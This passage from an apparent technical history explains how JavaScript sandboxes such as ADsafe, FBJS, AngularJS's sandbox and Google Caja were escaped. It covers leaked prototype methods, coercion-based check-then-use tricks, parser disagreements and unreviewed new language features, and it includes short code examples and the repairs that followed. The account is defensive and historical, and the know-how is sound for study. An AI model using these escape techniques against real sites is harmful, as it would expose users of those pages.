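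This argument applies more strongly to AngularJS than to FBJS or ADsafe. FBJS and ADsafe gave guest code wrappers designed for untrusted code, while an AngularJS expression started with references meant for the site's own code. AngularJS's record is therefore weaker evidence about how well a sandbox designed for hostile code might do. It is better evidence about repair, because a well-funded team spent more than three years blocking individual routes to the same few objects and attackers kept finding others.

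The sandbox did make some attacks harder. The guide acknowledges that it reduced exposure, and the security firm Synopsys described one case where it may have helped. AngularJS has a filter called `orderBy` that sorts a list by a given field and evaluates the field name as an expression. A developer who let the page's address choose the field, perhaps so that users could share links to sorted tables, unknowingly let strangers supply code. Most of the known escapes failed there because `orderBy` evaluated the expression against each item in the list, and the items lacked the scope methods those escapes used. The protection came as much from giving the expression fewer references as from the list of forbidden ones. Synopsys expected further research to defeat this protection, and Heyes's later attacks did so in several versions of AngularJS.

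Synopsys advised against staying on the old version to keep the sandbox. The better repair was to accept the requested field only if it exactly matched the name of an existing field, such as `name`, `phone` or `age`. This also checks text supplied by an outsider, but it allows only a few exact strings, so there is no program to analyze.

Version 1.6.0 came out on 8 December 2016. Its changelog lists the removal under performance improvements. The earlier announcement reported a gain of about 14% in a benchmark for parsing complex expressions.

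The idea outlived AngularJS's own sandbox in a separate package, Angular Expressions, which offers the same expression language to other JavaScript programs and has its own sandbox. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Angular-Expressions package* lists flaws from 2021 and 2024 that let a hostile expression run arbitrary code. A notice on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, describes an earlier flaw that used constructors. The 2024 flaw also involved constructors. A short expression that read a prototype's constructor returned an object when it should have returned `undefined`. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-54152 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the system itself, and version 1.4.3 of the package fixed it. The fix came eleven years after AngularJS first blocked the `Function` constructor.

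## Why did lists of forbidden names fail on real web pages?

`htmlEncode`, one of the two methods that leaked the global object from FBJS, is not part of JavaScript. Facebook wrote it and added it to `String.prototype`, the object from which every string on a page inherits. Any script can make an addition of this kind:

```js
String.prototype.shout = function () {
  return this.toUpperCase() + "!";
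};
"hello".shout();          // "HELLO!"
```

If a script adds a `shout` method to `String.prototype`, every string on the page has that method, including the strings that a guest creates. Hiding the names `Object` and `Array` from the guest does not separate it from the host. Google Caja's *Global Object Poisoning* explains that each frame has its own set of built-in objects, and that a program uses them whenever it writes an array or object with `[]` or `{}`.

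Facebook owned both the page and the denylist, so it could at least inspect everything it had added. Maffeis and Taly note that a denylist can work if its makers know in advance the code of every function already on the page. ADsafe's makers could not know this. In 2008 slides for TC39, JavaScript's standards committee, Crockford listed eleven forbidden words. His ADsafe page, still online, lists ten, without `apply` and `call` but with `stack`. He could revise the list as people discovered dangers in the language or in browsers, but he could not list a method that a publisher had invented for its own pages.

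### A shortcut and a convenience

People magazine's website had added a method called `right` to strings. It returned the last few characters, so `"thermometer".right(5)` gave `"meter"`. If the caller asked for more characters than the string had, the function returned `this`.

Finifter and colleagues showed that this shortcut could defeat ADsafe. As with `htmlEncode`, a guest could call `right` detached from any string, which made `this` the global object. If the guest also requested enough characters, the function took the shortcut and returned the global object to the guest. JSLint allowed the call because `right` was not on the denylist.

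The function worked for every call the magazine's own scripts were likely to make, so its developers had no reason to notice the leak. Returning a new string instead of `this` would have closed it, but only someone who expected hostile code on the page would have thought to do that.

On Twitter, the dangerous method was a deliberate feature. The site used Prototype, a popular library that mainly added useful methods to JavaScript's built-in prototypes. One of them, `evalScripts`, finds script tags inside a string and runs their contents. ADsafe bans `eval`, but a guest program on Twitter could put its code in a string and have the library call `eval` for it. Prototype's developers had assumed that only the site's own scripts would call the method, which was reasonable until a page included someone else's program. The same attack would have worked on every site that used the library.

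Maffeis and Taly had already come across the Prototype library while trying to prove that the 2007 version of ADsafe kept guest code from accessing global variables. ADsafe added its rule about prototypes because of their report.

### Ninety popular pages

According to its documentation, ADsafe was safe on any web page, but that rule prohibited something that web pages did. Finifter and colleagues set out to learn how often pages broke the rule.

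The researchers modified WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari and, at that time, Chrome, to record every case in which one object became a property of another. The record formed a graph of the page's memory, with objects as points and properties as links. A proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the web, inserted a script into each page before any of the publisher's code. This script was a "maximal guest", meant to create one of each kind of built-in object that ADsafe let an advertisement have.

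The browser followed links outward from those objects and marked everything it reached as *vetted*, on the assumption that ADsafe's designers had examined everything a guest could reach on an empty page. It ignored links whose names ADsafe banned, except `__proto__`. Guest code may not use that name, but the engine follows the link whenever it looks up an inherited property. All other objects counted as *unvetted*, even `document`, which exists on an empty page but which the guest can't reach.

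Then the publisher's own scripts ran, and the browser flagged a new link as *suspicious* whenever one of them attached an unvetted object to a vetted one. For example, adding a `right` property to `String.prototype` creates such a link. A second script, inserted after the page's HTML, ended the recording.

In May 2009, Finifter and colleagues applied this to Alexa's list of the 100 most visited websites in the United States. They left out nine adult sites and one that redirected to another site on the list. If a home page served only as an entrance to the site, they picked a page more likely to carry advertising, such as the first page Facebook shows after login.

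The browser found the suspicious links automatically, but the researchers had to decide which were dangerous. They read the source of the exposed functions, using a simple text search to help find `eval` and functions that return `this`. They counted a site as exploitable only if they could write a guest that escaped, and they moved on to the next site after one success. The reading took them hours, and an attacker targeting a single site would have needed less time.

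Of the 90 pages, 53 (59%) exposed at least one new property to the guest, and 33 (37%) had at least one method that let it escape. In every escape the guest could run any script it liked with the full authority of the page. The site-by-site counts give this breakdown:

| Suspicious links on the page | Pages | Pages with a working escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 |
| 1 to 19 | 30 | 11 |
| 20 or more | 23 | 22 |

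The one exception in the last row was tagged.com, whose 44 links all led to plain data. Adding little did not guarantee a publisher's safety either, because the only suspicious link on people.com was `right`. The New York Times page had 61 suspicious links, so it was among the exploitable ones. Four months before the false virus warning, an advertisement that had passed ADsafe's checker could have taken over the newspaper's whole window.

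The 37% is a lower bound for these pages because scripts could add methods after the recording stopped, the maximal guest left out number and Boolean objects by mistake, and the researchers may have missed escapes in code they read. It can't be generalized to the whole web, since the most visited sites may have had more elaborate code than most. The researchers demonstrated the escapes with guests they had written themselves, and they knew of no real attack of this kind on Twitter.

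### Could publishers have left the prototypes alone?

Publishers broke the rule, but it was hard to follow. Twitter, for instance, had not written the method that made it vulnerable. Maffeis and Taly called the rule "only a partial solution", because whoever edited a page had to meet a complicated requirement without being told how. Finifter (2010) added in *Talk Notes* that a publisher who finds one advertising network's demands too strict can sell the space through another. He also expected dangerous methods to return whenever a site changed its code.

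A repeat of the 2009 survey would probably find fewer exposed methods. Web developers now generally regard extending the built-in prototypes as bad practice because it causes conflicts between libraries, according to Chrome for Developers' *SmooshGate FAQ*. The Prototype library was on 0.3% of websites in March 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Prototype for websites* (2026). MooTools, another library that extends prototypes, was on 0.5%, according to a wider table from W3Techs (2026).

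Old pages stay online, however, and JavaScript's own designers have had to work around them. In 2014 they planned to give arrays a `contains` method. Jason Orendorff of Mozilla reported on the standards mailing list that Mozilla was withdrawing the method because it conflicted with MooTools (*Having a non-enumerable Array.prototype.contains may not be web-compatible*, 2014).

MooTools caused trouble again in 2018, over a method called `flatten`. The library adds its own `flatten` to arrays, then loops over its array methods to copy them to its collections of page elements. This kind of loop picks up methods added by scripts but skips the browser's own. When a test version of Firefox supplied a built-in `flatten`, MooTools overwrote it, but the loop still skipped the name. As a result, `flatten` was never copied, and at least one popular site broke. Fixing MooTools would not have helped sites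 that nobody maintained, so the committee renamed the new method `flat`.

TC39 met the problem again with a feature for grouping array items. Its *proposal-array-grouping* reports about 660 web origins (roughly, separate sites) that used old versions of Sugar, a library that put its own `groupBy` on arrays. A second name, `group`, broke other code, and the committee gave up on adding the feature to the array prototype and attached it to `Object` and `Map` instead.

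The comparison is a little unfair to advertising networks. A browser maker has to avoid breaking old sites, whereas a network could test each publisher's page with a tool like the one from 2009 and decline to serve those that fail. It would lose business by doing so, and would have to test again after every change to a page. Where one organization owns everything on the page the rule is far more practical, though Facebook was in that position and still overlooked `htmlEncode`. (Later sandboxes froze the built-in objects so that they did not have to depend on anyone's restraint.)

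The list would have become incomplete even if every publisher had obeyed it, because browsers add new methods. Chrome 69, for example, gave every array two, `flat` and `flatMap`. They may be harmless, but nobody writing a denylist in 2009 could have considered them, and someone would have to examine them before trusting the old list in a new browser.

### From forbidden names to permitted ones

Maffeis and Taly proposed tailoring the denylist to each page by having the publisher supply two lists of property names, those that guest code must not write to and those that it must not use at all. They had no automatic way to produce these lists, and a page with a large library might have to forbid so many names that few advertisements could run there. Advertisements would also have had to pass a different test for each publisher, which would have removed much of the appeal of checking for networks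 that resell space.

Gatekeeper, a research system of the same period, analyzed the guest and the host page together. This supplies the missing context, but Finifter and colleagues thought it awkward for advertising, because an ad network seldom has the source code of every page that shows its ads.

Their own remedy, Blancura, requires no knowledge of the page. A guest may use only property names that begin with its own prefix, which Blancura builds from the identifier that ADsafe already requires for each widget. Where an ADsafe guest would set `reading.celsius`, a Blancura guest has to write:

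```js
reading.BLANCURA_WEATHER_celsius = 21;
```

The checker enforces this for names in the program's text. For names that the program computes, Blancura uses ADsafe's run-time check, but tests for the prefix instead of consulting the denylist. Every string still has the method `right`, but the guest has no permitted way to access it.

On its own, the rule would also block harmless built-in methods such as `indexOf`, which finds one piece of text inside another. Blancura's library therefore adds a second, prefixed name for each method that its designers have examined and consider safe. The prefixed name refers to the same function, so the guest can still call it. Risky built-in methods such as `concat` don't get a prefixed name.

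The change took a 43-line patch to ADsafe's checker. Finifter and colleagues also wrote a translator that adds the prefixes to an existing ADsafe widget, so programmers don't have to type them. The translator leaves correctly prefixed code unchanged, so an advertising network can verify a widget by running the translator on it and checking that nothing changes. The longer names had no measurable effect on speed, because JavaScript engines convert property names to numbers before running a program.

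Every Blancura program also obeys ADsafe's rules, so the new checker accepts nothing that the old one would have rejected. Finifter adds the condition that Blancura's library must not expose a dangerous object to the guest code. Someone must still judge each item that an allowlist permits. Cursor, which makes an AI coding agent, includes an allowlist among the settings that let trusted actions run without a person's approval. Its documentation describes these settings as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

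The main difference between the two kinds of list is that omissions are more dangerous in a denylist than in an allowlist. When a denylist omits a dangerous method, nothing breaks, so an attacker may be the first to notice. Leaving a harmless method off an allowlist stops some widget from working, and its programmer complains. An allowlist also blocks a publisher's new methods by default, even if the people who wrote the list have never heard of them.

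Blancura did not prevent every leak. JavaScript calls `toString` and `valueOf` automatically, so a prefix cannot stop a guest from reaching a dangerous version of either method that the host has installed. Among the 90 sites, only Facebook had replaced either method, and its version was harmless. A guest could also list the names of an object's properties, including inherited ones. This could reveal a sensitive name that the host had stored on a shared prototype, or the presence and identifiers of other guests on the page. Finifter and colleagues could have banned the loop that lists these names, but they kept it for compatibility with ADsafe after finding no site that stored sensitive names on shared prototypes.

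### The same text on another page

JSLint would have approved the same advertisement for Wikipedia, where the survey found no suspicious links, and for Twitter, where it found 60. The advertisement could be contained on Wikipedia but could take control of the page on Twitter. A checker that reads only the guest's code cannot distinguish these cases. Its verdict can be correct for both pages only if its rules stop the guest from using anything the page adds, as Blancura's rules mostly did.

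Shared prototypes can also carry an attack in the other direction. Cornelissen and Balliu (2026), in *Memory Safety Isn't All You Need*, analyze attacks in which the outsider supplies only data. In *prototype pollution*, a careless program lets that data choose a property name and so write a value onto a shared prototype. Another part of the program later reads the value through an unrelated object and uses it in a sensitive operation. On people.com, the guest could have read what the host wrote onto a shared prototype. In both cases, an object that the language gives to two pieces of code connects them even though they never interact directly. Cornelissen and Balliu find the same structure in attacks on Python's classes and on the browser's DOM.

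Whether code contains an accidental flaw can also depend on what surrounds it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined the datasets used to test machine-learning tools for finding vulnerabilities. Most such research gives the tool a single function and asks whether it contains a security flaw. One of the paper's examples is a function that divides by a number its caller supplies and crashes if the number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass zero, which the function's text does not reveal. In the most widely used datasets, more than 90% of functions could not be judged without such outside information.

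The tools still scored well, but Risse and colleagues got comparable scores from a simple model given only the word counts for each function, which suggests that the tools had learned accidental patterns in the data. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that naively adding context from the surrounding program does not solve the problem for large language models either.

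## How could a value pass a check and then change?

An allowlist can be complete and correct and still fail, because the value that trusted code checks may not be the value it goes on to use. In JavaScript the two can differ even when both come from the same variable. The cause is *implicit coercion*, the automatic conversion of a value when an operation needs a different type:

```js
const lamp = { colour: "red" };
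"My " + lamp;             // "My [object Object]"
```

The engine can only join text to text, so it turns `lamp` into a string by calling `lamp.toString()`. Maffeis and colleagues use a similar example to show that a program can use a property that its text never mentions. Here `lamp` inherits its `toString`, but a programmer can also supply one:

```js
const reading = {
  toString: function () { return "21 degrees"; }
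};
"Now " + reading;         // "Now 21 degrees"
```

A second method, `valueOf`, does the same job when the engine needs a number. According to Google Caja, many operators, including those for arithmetic and comparison, call such methods when applied to an object.

JavaScript lets programmers write methods that convert an object to a string or a number, so they can decide how a temperature or a date appears in a sentence. But a conversion method is an ordinary function and can return a different result each time it is called. When trusted code treats an object from untrusted code as a string or a number, it may run the untrusted code during a security check. The object may then pass the check and convert to a different value on the next line.

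### Dividing by an object

Politz and colleagues explain the danger with a function that is supposed to prevent division by zero. In essence it looks like this:

```js
function safeDiv(x, y) {
  if (y != 0) {
    return x / y;
  }
  throw "violation";
}
```

`safeDiv` works with numbers. `safeDiv(10, 2)` returns 5, and `safeDiv(10, 0)` stops with an error. Now suppose a guest passes an object as `y`, and its `valueOf` method returns 1 on the first call and 0 on the second.

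The function's second line compares `y` with 0. The engine needs a number for the comparison, so it calls `y.valueOf()`, which returns 1, and the check passes. The third line divides `x` by `y`. The engine did not keep the earlier result, so it calls `y.valueOf()` again. This time the method returns 0, and the function divides by zero despite the check.

If a divisor passes a check for zero and then changes to zero, nothing breaks, because dividing 10 by zero in JavaScript gives `Infinity`. A change after the check matters much more when the check is on a web address or the type of a page element.

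Replacing `!=` with the strict operator `!==`, which never converts its operands, would not help. An object is never strictly equal to a number, so every object would pass. (The listing that Politz and colleagues print does use `!==`, but their explanation depends on `!=`.) Their repair tests the type first:

```js
if (typeof y === "number" && typeof x === "number" && y != 0)
```

`typeof` returns a value's type without calling any of the value's methods, so the guest cannot influence the result. If `y` is a plain number, the engine doesn't need to convert it, so the division must use the same value that was checked. The test on `x` stops the guest's code from running halfway through a trusted function, though it isn't needed to prevent division by zero.

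### Two flaws in ADsafe

ADsafe's library already contained many type tests of this sort, but the flaws were in functions that lacked one. *ADsafety*, by Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, describes JSLint's ban on guest-written `toString` and `valueOf` methods as a further precaution.

Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly reported the first in 2010, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*. It was in `dom.tag`, which looks up the type of a new element in an allowlist before creating it. The lookup converted the guest's value to a string, and the browser's own function for creating elements then converted it again. A guest could therefore pass an object whose `toString` method returned the name of a harmless element the first time and `script` the second, and so load code that JSLint had not checked.

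ADsafe's list of names was fine, but ADsafe assumed that a guest would pass a string. Maffeis and colleagues sketch the check as a ban on the single name `script`, while Politz and colleagues show a table of permitted names. The attack works equally well against either.

Crockford fixed the flaw promptly. Maffeis and colleagues suggested a way to avoid it by construction, which is to give the browser a string from the host's own table instead of the guest's value:

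```js
const permitted = { p: "p", div: "div", b: "b" };
document.createElement(permitted[name]);
```

The engine still converts `name` once to find the entry, and this may still run a guest's method. But the browser receives the host's string, which the guest can't control.

The second flaw was in `style`, the function a guest uses to change how its elements look. A style can contain the address of an outside file, such as a background image. ADsafe was meant to keep guests from loading such files, so `style` searched the guest's value for the letters `url` and stopped with an error if it found them. If the value was an object, the search converted it to a string by calling its `toString` method, as the lookup in `dom.tag` did. The browser converted the object again when it applied the style, so `toString` could return a harmless word for the search and an address for the browser.

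An unwanted image would have been a minor breach, but in Firefox a style could also attach an XBL file, which could contain arbitrary JavaScript. Politz and colleagues used this to run code of their choice on the page. They found the flaw with a type checker they had built for ADsafe's library.

JSLint bans guest-written `toString` methods, so it should have stopped the study's demonstration before it ran. The study also found that JSLint let through some forbidden property names, and Crockford corrected that error too.

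For `style`, he added a short function called `string_check`, which uses `typeof` and throws an error unless its argument is a plain string. Eighteen functions in the library, including `dom.tag`, now call it. Politz and colleagues did not consider the others exploitable, but passing them an object instead of a string would have made them behave in unintended ways.

### Facebook's test for objects

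FBJS had the same weakness in `idx`, the function that checked computed property names. In the March 2009 version, `idx` looked up the guest's value in a denylist. The lookup converted the value to a string, but `idx` then returned the original value, which the browser converted again. Facebook had foreseen the danger, so `idx` first tested whether the value was an object and, if it was, replaced it with a harmless name.

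The test used `instanceof Object`, which searches a value's prototype chain for `Object.prototype` rather than reporting the value's type, as `typeof` does. An object with no prototype has no chain to search, so `instanceof` returns false, as it does for a plain string.

Such objects are rare, but Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly identified Safari's scope objects as an example in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*. Applications could still obtain these objects after Facebook's earlier repair. An application could give a scope object a changeable `toString` method, pass the object through `idx` and escape the sandbox.

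Facebook fixed the problem in `ref`, the function that checked the value of `this`. In Safari, `ref` now also refused objects that could get past the `instanceof` test. This closed the known route to those objects, but Facebook did not change `idx`, the function that mishandled them. Maffeis and colleagues were not satisfied, because another browser might have objects without a prototype that an application could reach without using `this`.

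They also thought it unnecessary to ban objects as property names. Their version of the check accepts an object and converts it only once. It stores the guest's value and gives the engine a new object with a host-written `toString` method. When the engine needs the property name, it calls this method, which converts the guest's value to a string, compares the string with the denylist, and returns either that same string or a harmless substitute.

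The guest's own method may run during this process and may return anything, but it runs at most once, so the engine uses the same string that the host checked. The new object preserves the order of events. In ordinary JavaScript, the engine converts a computed name just before it looks up the property, and a check that converted the name earlier could change how a legitimate program behaves.

### Time of check and time of use

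Security engineers call this kind of mistake a *time of check to time of use* error. A program checks something, which then changes before the program uses it. In the textbook case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a file with a certain name, and then opens the file with that name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one that the user isn't allowed to write to. The New York Times made the same mistake over a period of days, when it accepted an advertiser based on one advertisement and then displayed another.

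An attack on files usually needs good timing, because the swap has to happen in the very short gap between the check and the use, and it may take many attempts. Coercion doesn't require timing, because the trusted code itself calls the guest's method once for the check and again for the use. The method only has to count its calls and return a different value on the second. The remedies are similar, because a careful program opens the file once and checks the file it has opened, just as the replacement for `idx` converts a name once and checks the result.

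A static checker that reads the guest's program has little chance of recognizing such an attack. The program contains an object with a method whose result varies and a call to a function that the sandbox provides, and neither is suspicious. If an object represents a clock, for instance, its `toString` method should return something different each time. The danger came from ADsafe's own `style` function, which converted its argument twice, and nothing in the advertisement showed that it did. Once `style` tested the type of its argument, the same advertisement could no longer use it to do harm.

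A checker also cannot always predict which conversions a program will cause. Maffeis and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine, for every program, exactly which properties the engine will use implicitly. They could only list the candidates, which in the version of JavaScript they studied were array indices and eleven names, including `toString` and `valueOf`. Their proof that guests cannot reach a forbidden property assumes that the host's denylist contains none of these.

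JSLint tried to avoid this difficulty by banning guests from defining conversion methods. If no guest can define one, every conversion uses a built-in method, which is safe as long as nobody has altered it. The ban is crude, and Politz and colleagues point out that it rejects even an object whose `valueOf` property is the number 10. It also makes the library's safety depend on JSLint catching every definition of a conversion method, which it did not do.

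Reviewers have to look for the fault in the trusted code, where it is also hard to see. The expression `y != 0` can call a function without looking like a function call, and a reviewer has to notice that one type test is missing from a library full of them. The assumption that a value is a string because it should be one also persisted after the web sandboxes, and it led to a flaw in the workflow tool n8n in 2026.

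### Wrappers without a checker

The problem is more serious for a sandbox that does not inspect the guest's program at all. Phung and colleagues proposed one in 2009, called *lightweight self-protecting JavaScript*. It leaves the guest's code unchanged and puts wrappers around the browser's built-in functions. When the guest calls one of these functions, the wrapper runs a *policy*, which is trusted code that decides whether to allow the call.

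The method was appealing because it needed neither a modified browser nor extensive rewriting. But no checker forbids guest code from defining its own conversion methods, so the wrappers and policies must handle any object a guest can build. Politz and colleagues observe that the formal model behind the design left out the semantics of JavaScript, and such a model cannot account for hidden calls to `toString`.

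In *Safe Wrappers and Sane Policies for Self Protecting JavaScript* (2012), Magazinius, Phung and Sands re-examined the proposal, which Phung had helped to write. They found a range of vulnerabilities in the implementation and found that writing policies for it was restrictive and error-prone. They offered a systematic way to avoid the vulnerabilities and added support for *declarative* policies, which they define as "policies upon which attacker code has no side effects".

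Converting a value only once may not be enough to protect a policy. Suppose a policy lets a guest open windows only at certain addresses. If the guest passes an object and the policy converts it to a string, the guest's conversion method runs while the policy is still deciding. Even if the policy keeps the string and never converts the object again, the method may have changed something else the policy relies on, such as a count of open windows. The wrapper can prevent this by giving the policy only plain strings and numbers, and refusing or converting everything else before the policy starts.

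It also matters who has to remember the precaution. In ADsafe, whoever wrote a library function had to call `string_check`, and a new function without the call could bring the flaw back. If the wrapper prepares the arguments, policy writers can compare an address with a list in the obvious way, without knowing that the comparison could otherwise run untrusted code.

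## What happens when the checker and the engine read a program differently?

A static checker analyzes the syntax tree that its own parser builds from a program's text. The browser then parses the same text with its JavaScript engine's parser and runs the result. If the two parsers build different trees, the browser runs a different program from the one the checker approved.

The simplest disagreement is a matter of age. The 2015 edition of the JavaScript standard added a shorter way to write functions:

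```js
var twice = x => x * 2;
twice(21);                // 42
```

An engine that follows the 2015 edition runs this, but a parser written for the 2009 edition stops at the arrow with a syntax error.

Browsers also differ from one another and from the standard. When Google began work on Caja, the standard required engines to delete certain invisible characters that control text layout before reading a program. According to Google's *Control Format Characters*, a page in Caja's documentation, Firefox deleted some of them, while Internet Explorer, Safari and Opera kept those and deleted others. An invisible character could determine whether a browser recognized the start of a comment, so text that a checker had skipped as a comment could run as code. A checker that deleted the characters first would match Firefox but not the other three. The standard's 2009 edition dropped this requirement,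 but a checker still had to handle the browsers people were using.

Finally, parsers have bugs, and some are approximate by design. Go, Google's programming language, has a template library that uses a JavaScript parser to insert data safely into scripts. According to an issue on the project's tracker, the parser is "best effort" and departs from the standard in places.

### Caja in Google Docs

The version of Caja that Google Docs used differed somewhat from the 2008 specification. When Lenz (2014) asked in *Dropping JsonML support in the Closure Compiler* whether anyone still needed that support, the Caja maintainer Kevin Reid replied that the project had deprecated its translator, the "cajoler". By then, browsers had adopted the 2009 JavaScript standard, which included strict mode and a built-in way to freeze objects. A newer mode of Caja called SES (Secure ECMAScript) relied on these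 features and let the browser run the guest's code largely as written.

SES was faster to build on but depended more on the engine. In February 2015, Mozilla fixed a Firefox bug that let guest code reopen objects that SES had closed to new properties (Mozilla, 2015).

SES also had to keep guests away from global variables. Before running a program, it searched the text for anything that could be a variable name. For each name, it removed the matching global variable or replaced it with a wrapper, so a guest that used `window` got Caja's version. This worked only if the search recognized every name that the browser would.

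Michał Bentkowski, a bug hunter, tested that assumption in the Apps Script feature of Google Docs and describes the results on the website of the security firm Securitum. Assembling a forbidden name from pieces did not work, because SES ran the same search on any string that the guest turned into code. But JavaScript lets a programmer replace a letter in a variable's name with its numeric code. The browser treats both spellings as the same name, but Caja's search did not recognize the alternative spelling. A guest could use it to get the real `window` and run code with the authority of docs.google.com.

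Google fixed this in about two weeks by decoding such spellings before the search. But the 2015 standard had just added a second notation for the same codes, mainly to make emoji and other unusual characters easier to write. Every modern browser except Firefox already accepted the new notation. Caja's open-source parser, acorn, followed the 2009 standard and rejected it as a syntax error, so the sandbox still held at this point.

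It failed because of a bug in how acorn handled comments. Browsers accept a few comment markers borrowed from HTML to support very old pages. Acorn recognized these markers but then skipped two characters too many, so it could miss the end of the line. When it did, it treated the next line as part of the comment, while the browser ran that line as code. Acorn would have rejected the new notation on that line if it had parsed it.

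Two weeks later Google released a more general repair, meant to cover every way of spelling the same name. Google Caja's advisory calls the naming flaws "a complete breach of the Caja sandbox". It adds that the team had included a "backstop" to make any future mistake with names harder to exploit.

About two months later, Bentkowski found that a demonstration page on Google's developer site still ran the old version of Caja, which contained the first flaw. Visitors would have had to enter the hostile code themselves, so he built a page that tricked them into dragging it into the demonstration page, though the trick worked only in Firefox. Google paid him $5,000 for the flaws in Docs and $3,133.70 for this one, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool*.

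### When the language grows

The next breach came from new browser features rather than a parser bug. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, reported that browsers had added new ways to run code from a string. One was an `import` expression. The others came with asynchronous functions, whose constructors turn strings into code much as `Function` does. SES had no rule for any of them, so a guest could use them to run arbitrary code. Caja's rules had blocked all the routes that existed when they were written, but Caja became unsafe when its users updated their browsers. New engine features later broke vm2, a sandbox for Node.js, in a similar way.

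A checker's developers can't expect JavaScript to lose features, either. In *Removal of language features*, a discussion among people who follow the standard, Isiah Meadows could name only one feature that the committee had removed.

Reid's team responded by making SES and Caja always parse and rewrite the guest's program, to guarantee that it stayed within the part of the language that Caja handled correctly. The project had gone back to translating nearly four years after deprecating its translator. The change combined two safeguards, which have different drawbacks. The browser runs the checker's output instead of the guest's text, and the checker rejects any syntax it does not recognize.

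### Running the checker's output

A host can discard the guest's text and print a new program from the syntax tree it has checked. This would have defeated the comment trick, because Acorn parsed the hidden line as a comment, so the instruction would not have appeared in the tree or the new program. The parser may still misread the guest's code, but the usual result is a broken widget, which is much better than one that escapes the sandbox.

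Reid reported that the repair made debugging harder for programmers. When a rewritten program fails, the error message gives a position in the rewritten text, which is useless to someone looking for a mistake in the original. The team was still looking for a solution when it released the repair.

Rewriting guest code also means relying on the browser to parse the output as intended. Caja filtered HTML as well as scripts. If a guest used an element that was not on the allowlist, Caja gave the element a harmless new name and kept its contents. But inside some HTML elements, browsers treat angle brackets as ordinary text, so Caja had not filtered those contents as markup. *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* (Reid, 2019) explained that once the element was renamed, the browser did read them as markup. The advisory called this a complete breach of the sandbox for page content, and version 6014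 fixed it.

The invisible characters posed a similar hazard. Google's page on them lists both rewriters and checkers as at risk, because an invisible character in a guest program's string can remain in the rewritten code.

The check also has to be the last step before the browser, so that nothing alters the output afterwards. Jupyter Notebook, a program for documents that combine text, code and results, had a vulnerability in 2018 because it sanitized the HTML in a notebook and then passed it to jQuery, a common JavaScript library that repaired invalid HTML. According to OSV's *CVE-2018-8768* (2018), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the repair made harmless HTML dangerous again.

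### Refusing unknown syntax

Caja's outdated parser refused unknown syntax by accident, but Bentkowski's second attack shows that refusal alone is not enough. A checker can refuse only what it examines, so the code that runs must also be the checker's own output. A checker that rewrites code must still refuse unknown syntax, because it might otherwise copy a construct it has no rule for straight into the output.

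Refusal means that guests have to wait for new features, and somebody has to study each one before admitting it. The developers of RestrictedPython, a maintained subset of Python, review every Python release, and RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* records their decisions. They refused a new form of unpacking. Two new built-in types needed no action, because guests can reach only the built-ins on an allowlist. The developers also found an old mistake during the review. Three attributes of asynchronous generators, objects that produce a series of values over time, were missing from the list of forbidden attributes, so they added them.

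RestrictedPython's developers have also allowed features and later withdrawn them. According to the project's changelog, version 4.0 allowed the ellipsis, Python's three-dot syntax, in May 2019, and version 5.0 banned it again that September because its effect on security was not entirely clear. More seriously, version 6.0 allowed a new way to handle several errors at once, which the developers later withdrew over a possible sandbox escape, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety, a vulnerability scanner. Refusing features by default protects hosts from those nobody has reviewed, but reviewers can still approve an unsafe one.

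A host can also refuse suspicious text without parsing it. The company Agoric took over the development of SES, and its version searches the source for patterns such as HTML-style comment markers. According to an issue reposted as Lightrun's *Evasive transform for apparent HTML comments in quoted strings*, a full parser would be too large to carry at run time, and leaving it out reduces the amount of code that has to be trusted. This is consistent with Anderson's demand for a small mechanism. A pattern search also can't be wrong about where a comment ends, because it treats comments, strings and code alike.

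SES also rejects some safe programs because its filter checks the source text without fully parsing it. A string that contains a comment marker is enough to trigger a rejection, and so is a comment that mentions an `import` expression. Developers now use a separate tool, *@endo/evasive-transform*, to rewrite these harmless passages before SES checks them. Socket lists 4,724 weekly downloads for it. The tool can use a full parser because it runs when the developer builds the program, outside the code that the sandbox trusts. The arrangement is still awkward, because developers with safe programs have to learn how to get past the filter.

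### The end of Caja

Caja needed people to keep it up to date with browsers, and it was losing them. Its most prominent user, Apps Script, was the first to leave. In October 2015, Gupta (2015) announced in *Google Apps Script* that Apps Script would drop Caja and put its users' interfaces in iframes, which were faster and could do more. The switch covered all scripts from 6 July 2016, according to Google's *Enum SandboxMode*.

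Bombach (2016), in *Can Caja still be used in production?*, asked whether the German newspaper Die Welt could use Caja to show widgets written by students on its front page. He did not want iframes because they seemed to slow the page down, needed extra scripts to resize them, and made it hard for a widget to interact with the page. Much the same complaints had led to Caja's creation. Reid answered that iframes were far lighter than Caja wherever they could do the job. Caja would probably be fine for simple interactive content, but it did not support newer features such as WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics.

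Security work continued for a while. Besides the breaches already described, Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*, reported that an optional wrapper did not check its arguments properly. But the mailing list was nearly silent. The latest 30 of the 10,391 conversations on Google Caja Discuss span May 2016 to January 2020. Stay (2019), in *Status of other sources of SES?*, noted that very little had happened in Caja's code since 2014 and asked whether the old SES would receive the fixes made to the new one. Miller thought it unlikely, since neither of the companies he named, Agoric and Salesforce, would want to spend the effort. He advised everyone, "including Google", to switch.

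Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing its security flaws. Google said in its notice that nobody had actively maintained Caja or kept it up to date with web security research, and that as a result its own engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. It recommended its Closure toolkit to people who used Caja to sanitize HTML and CSS, but named no replacement for the part that ran untrusted JavaScript. The repository still had 209 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

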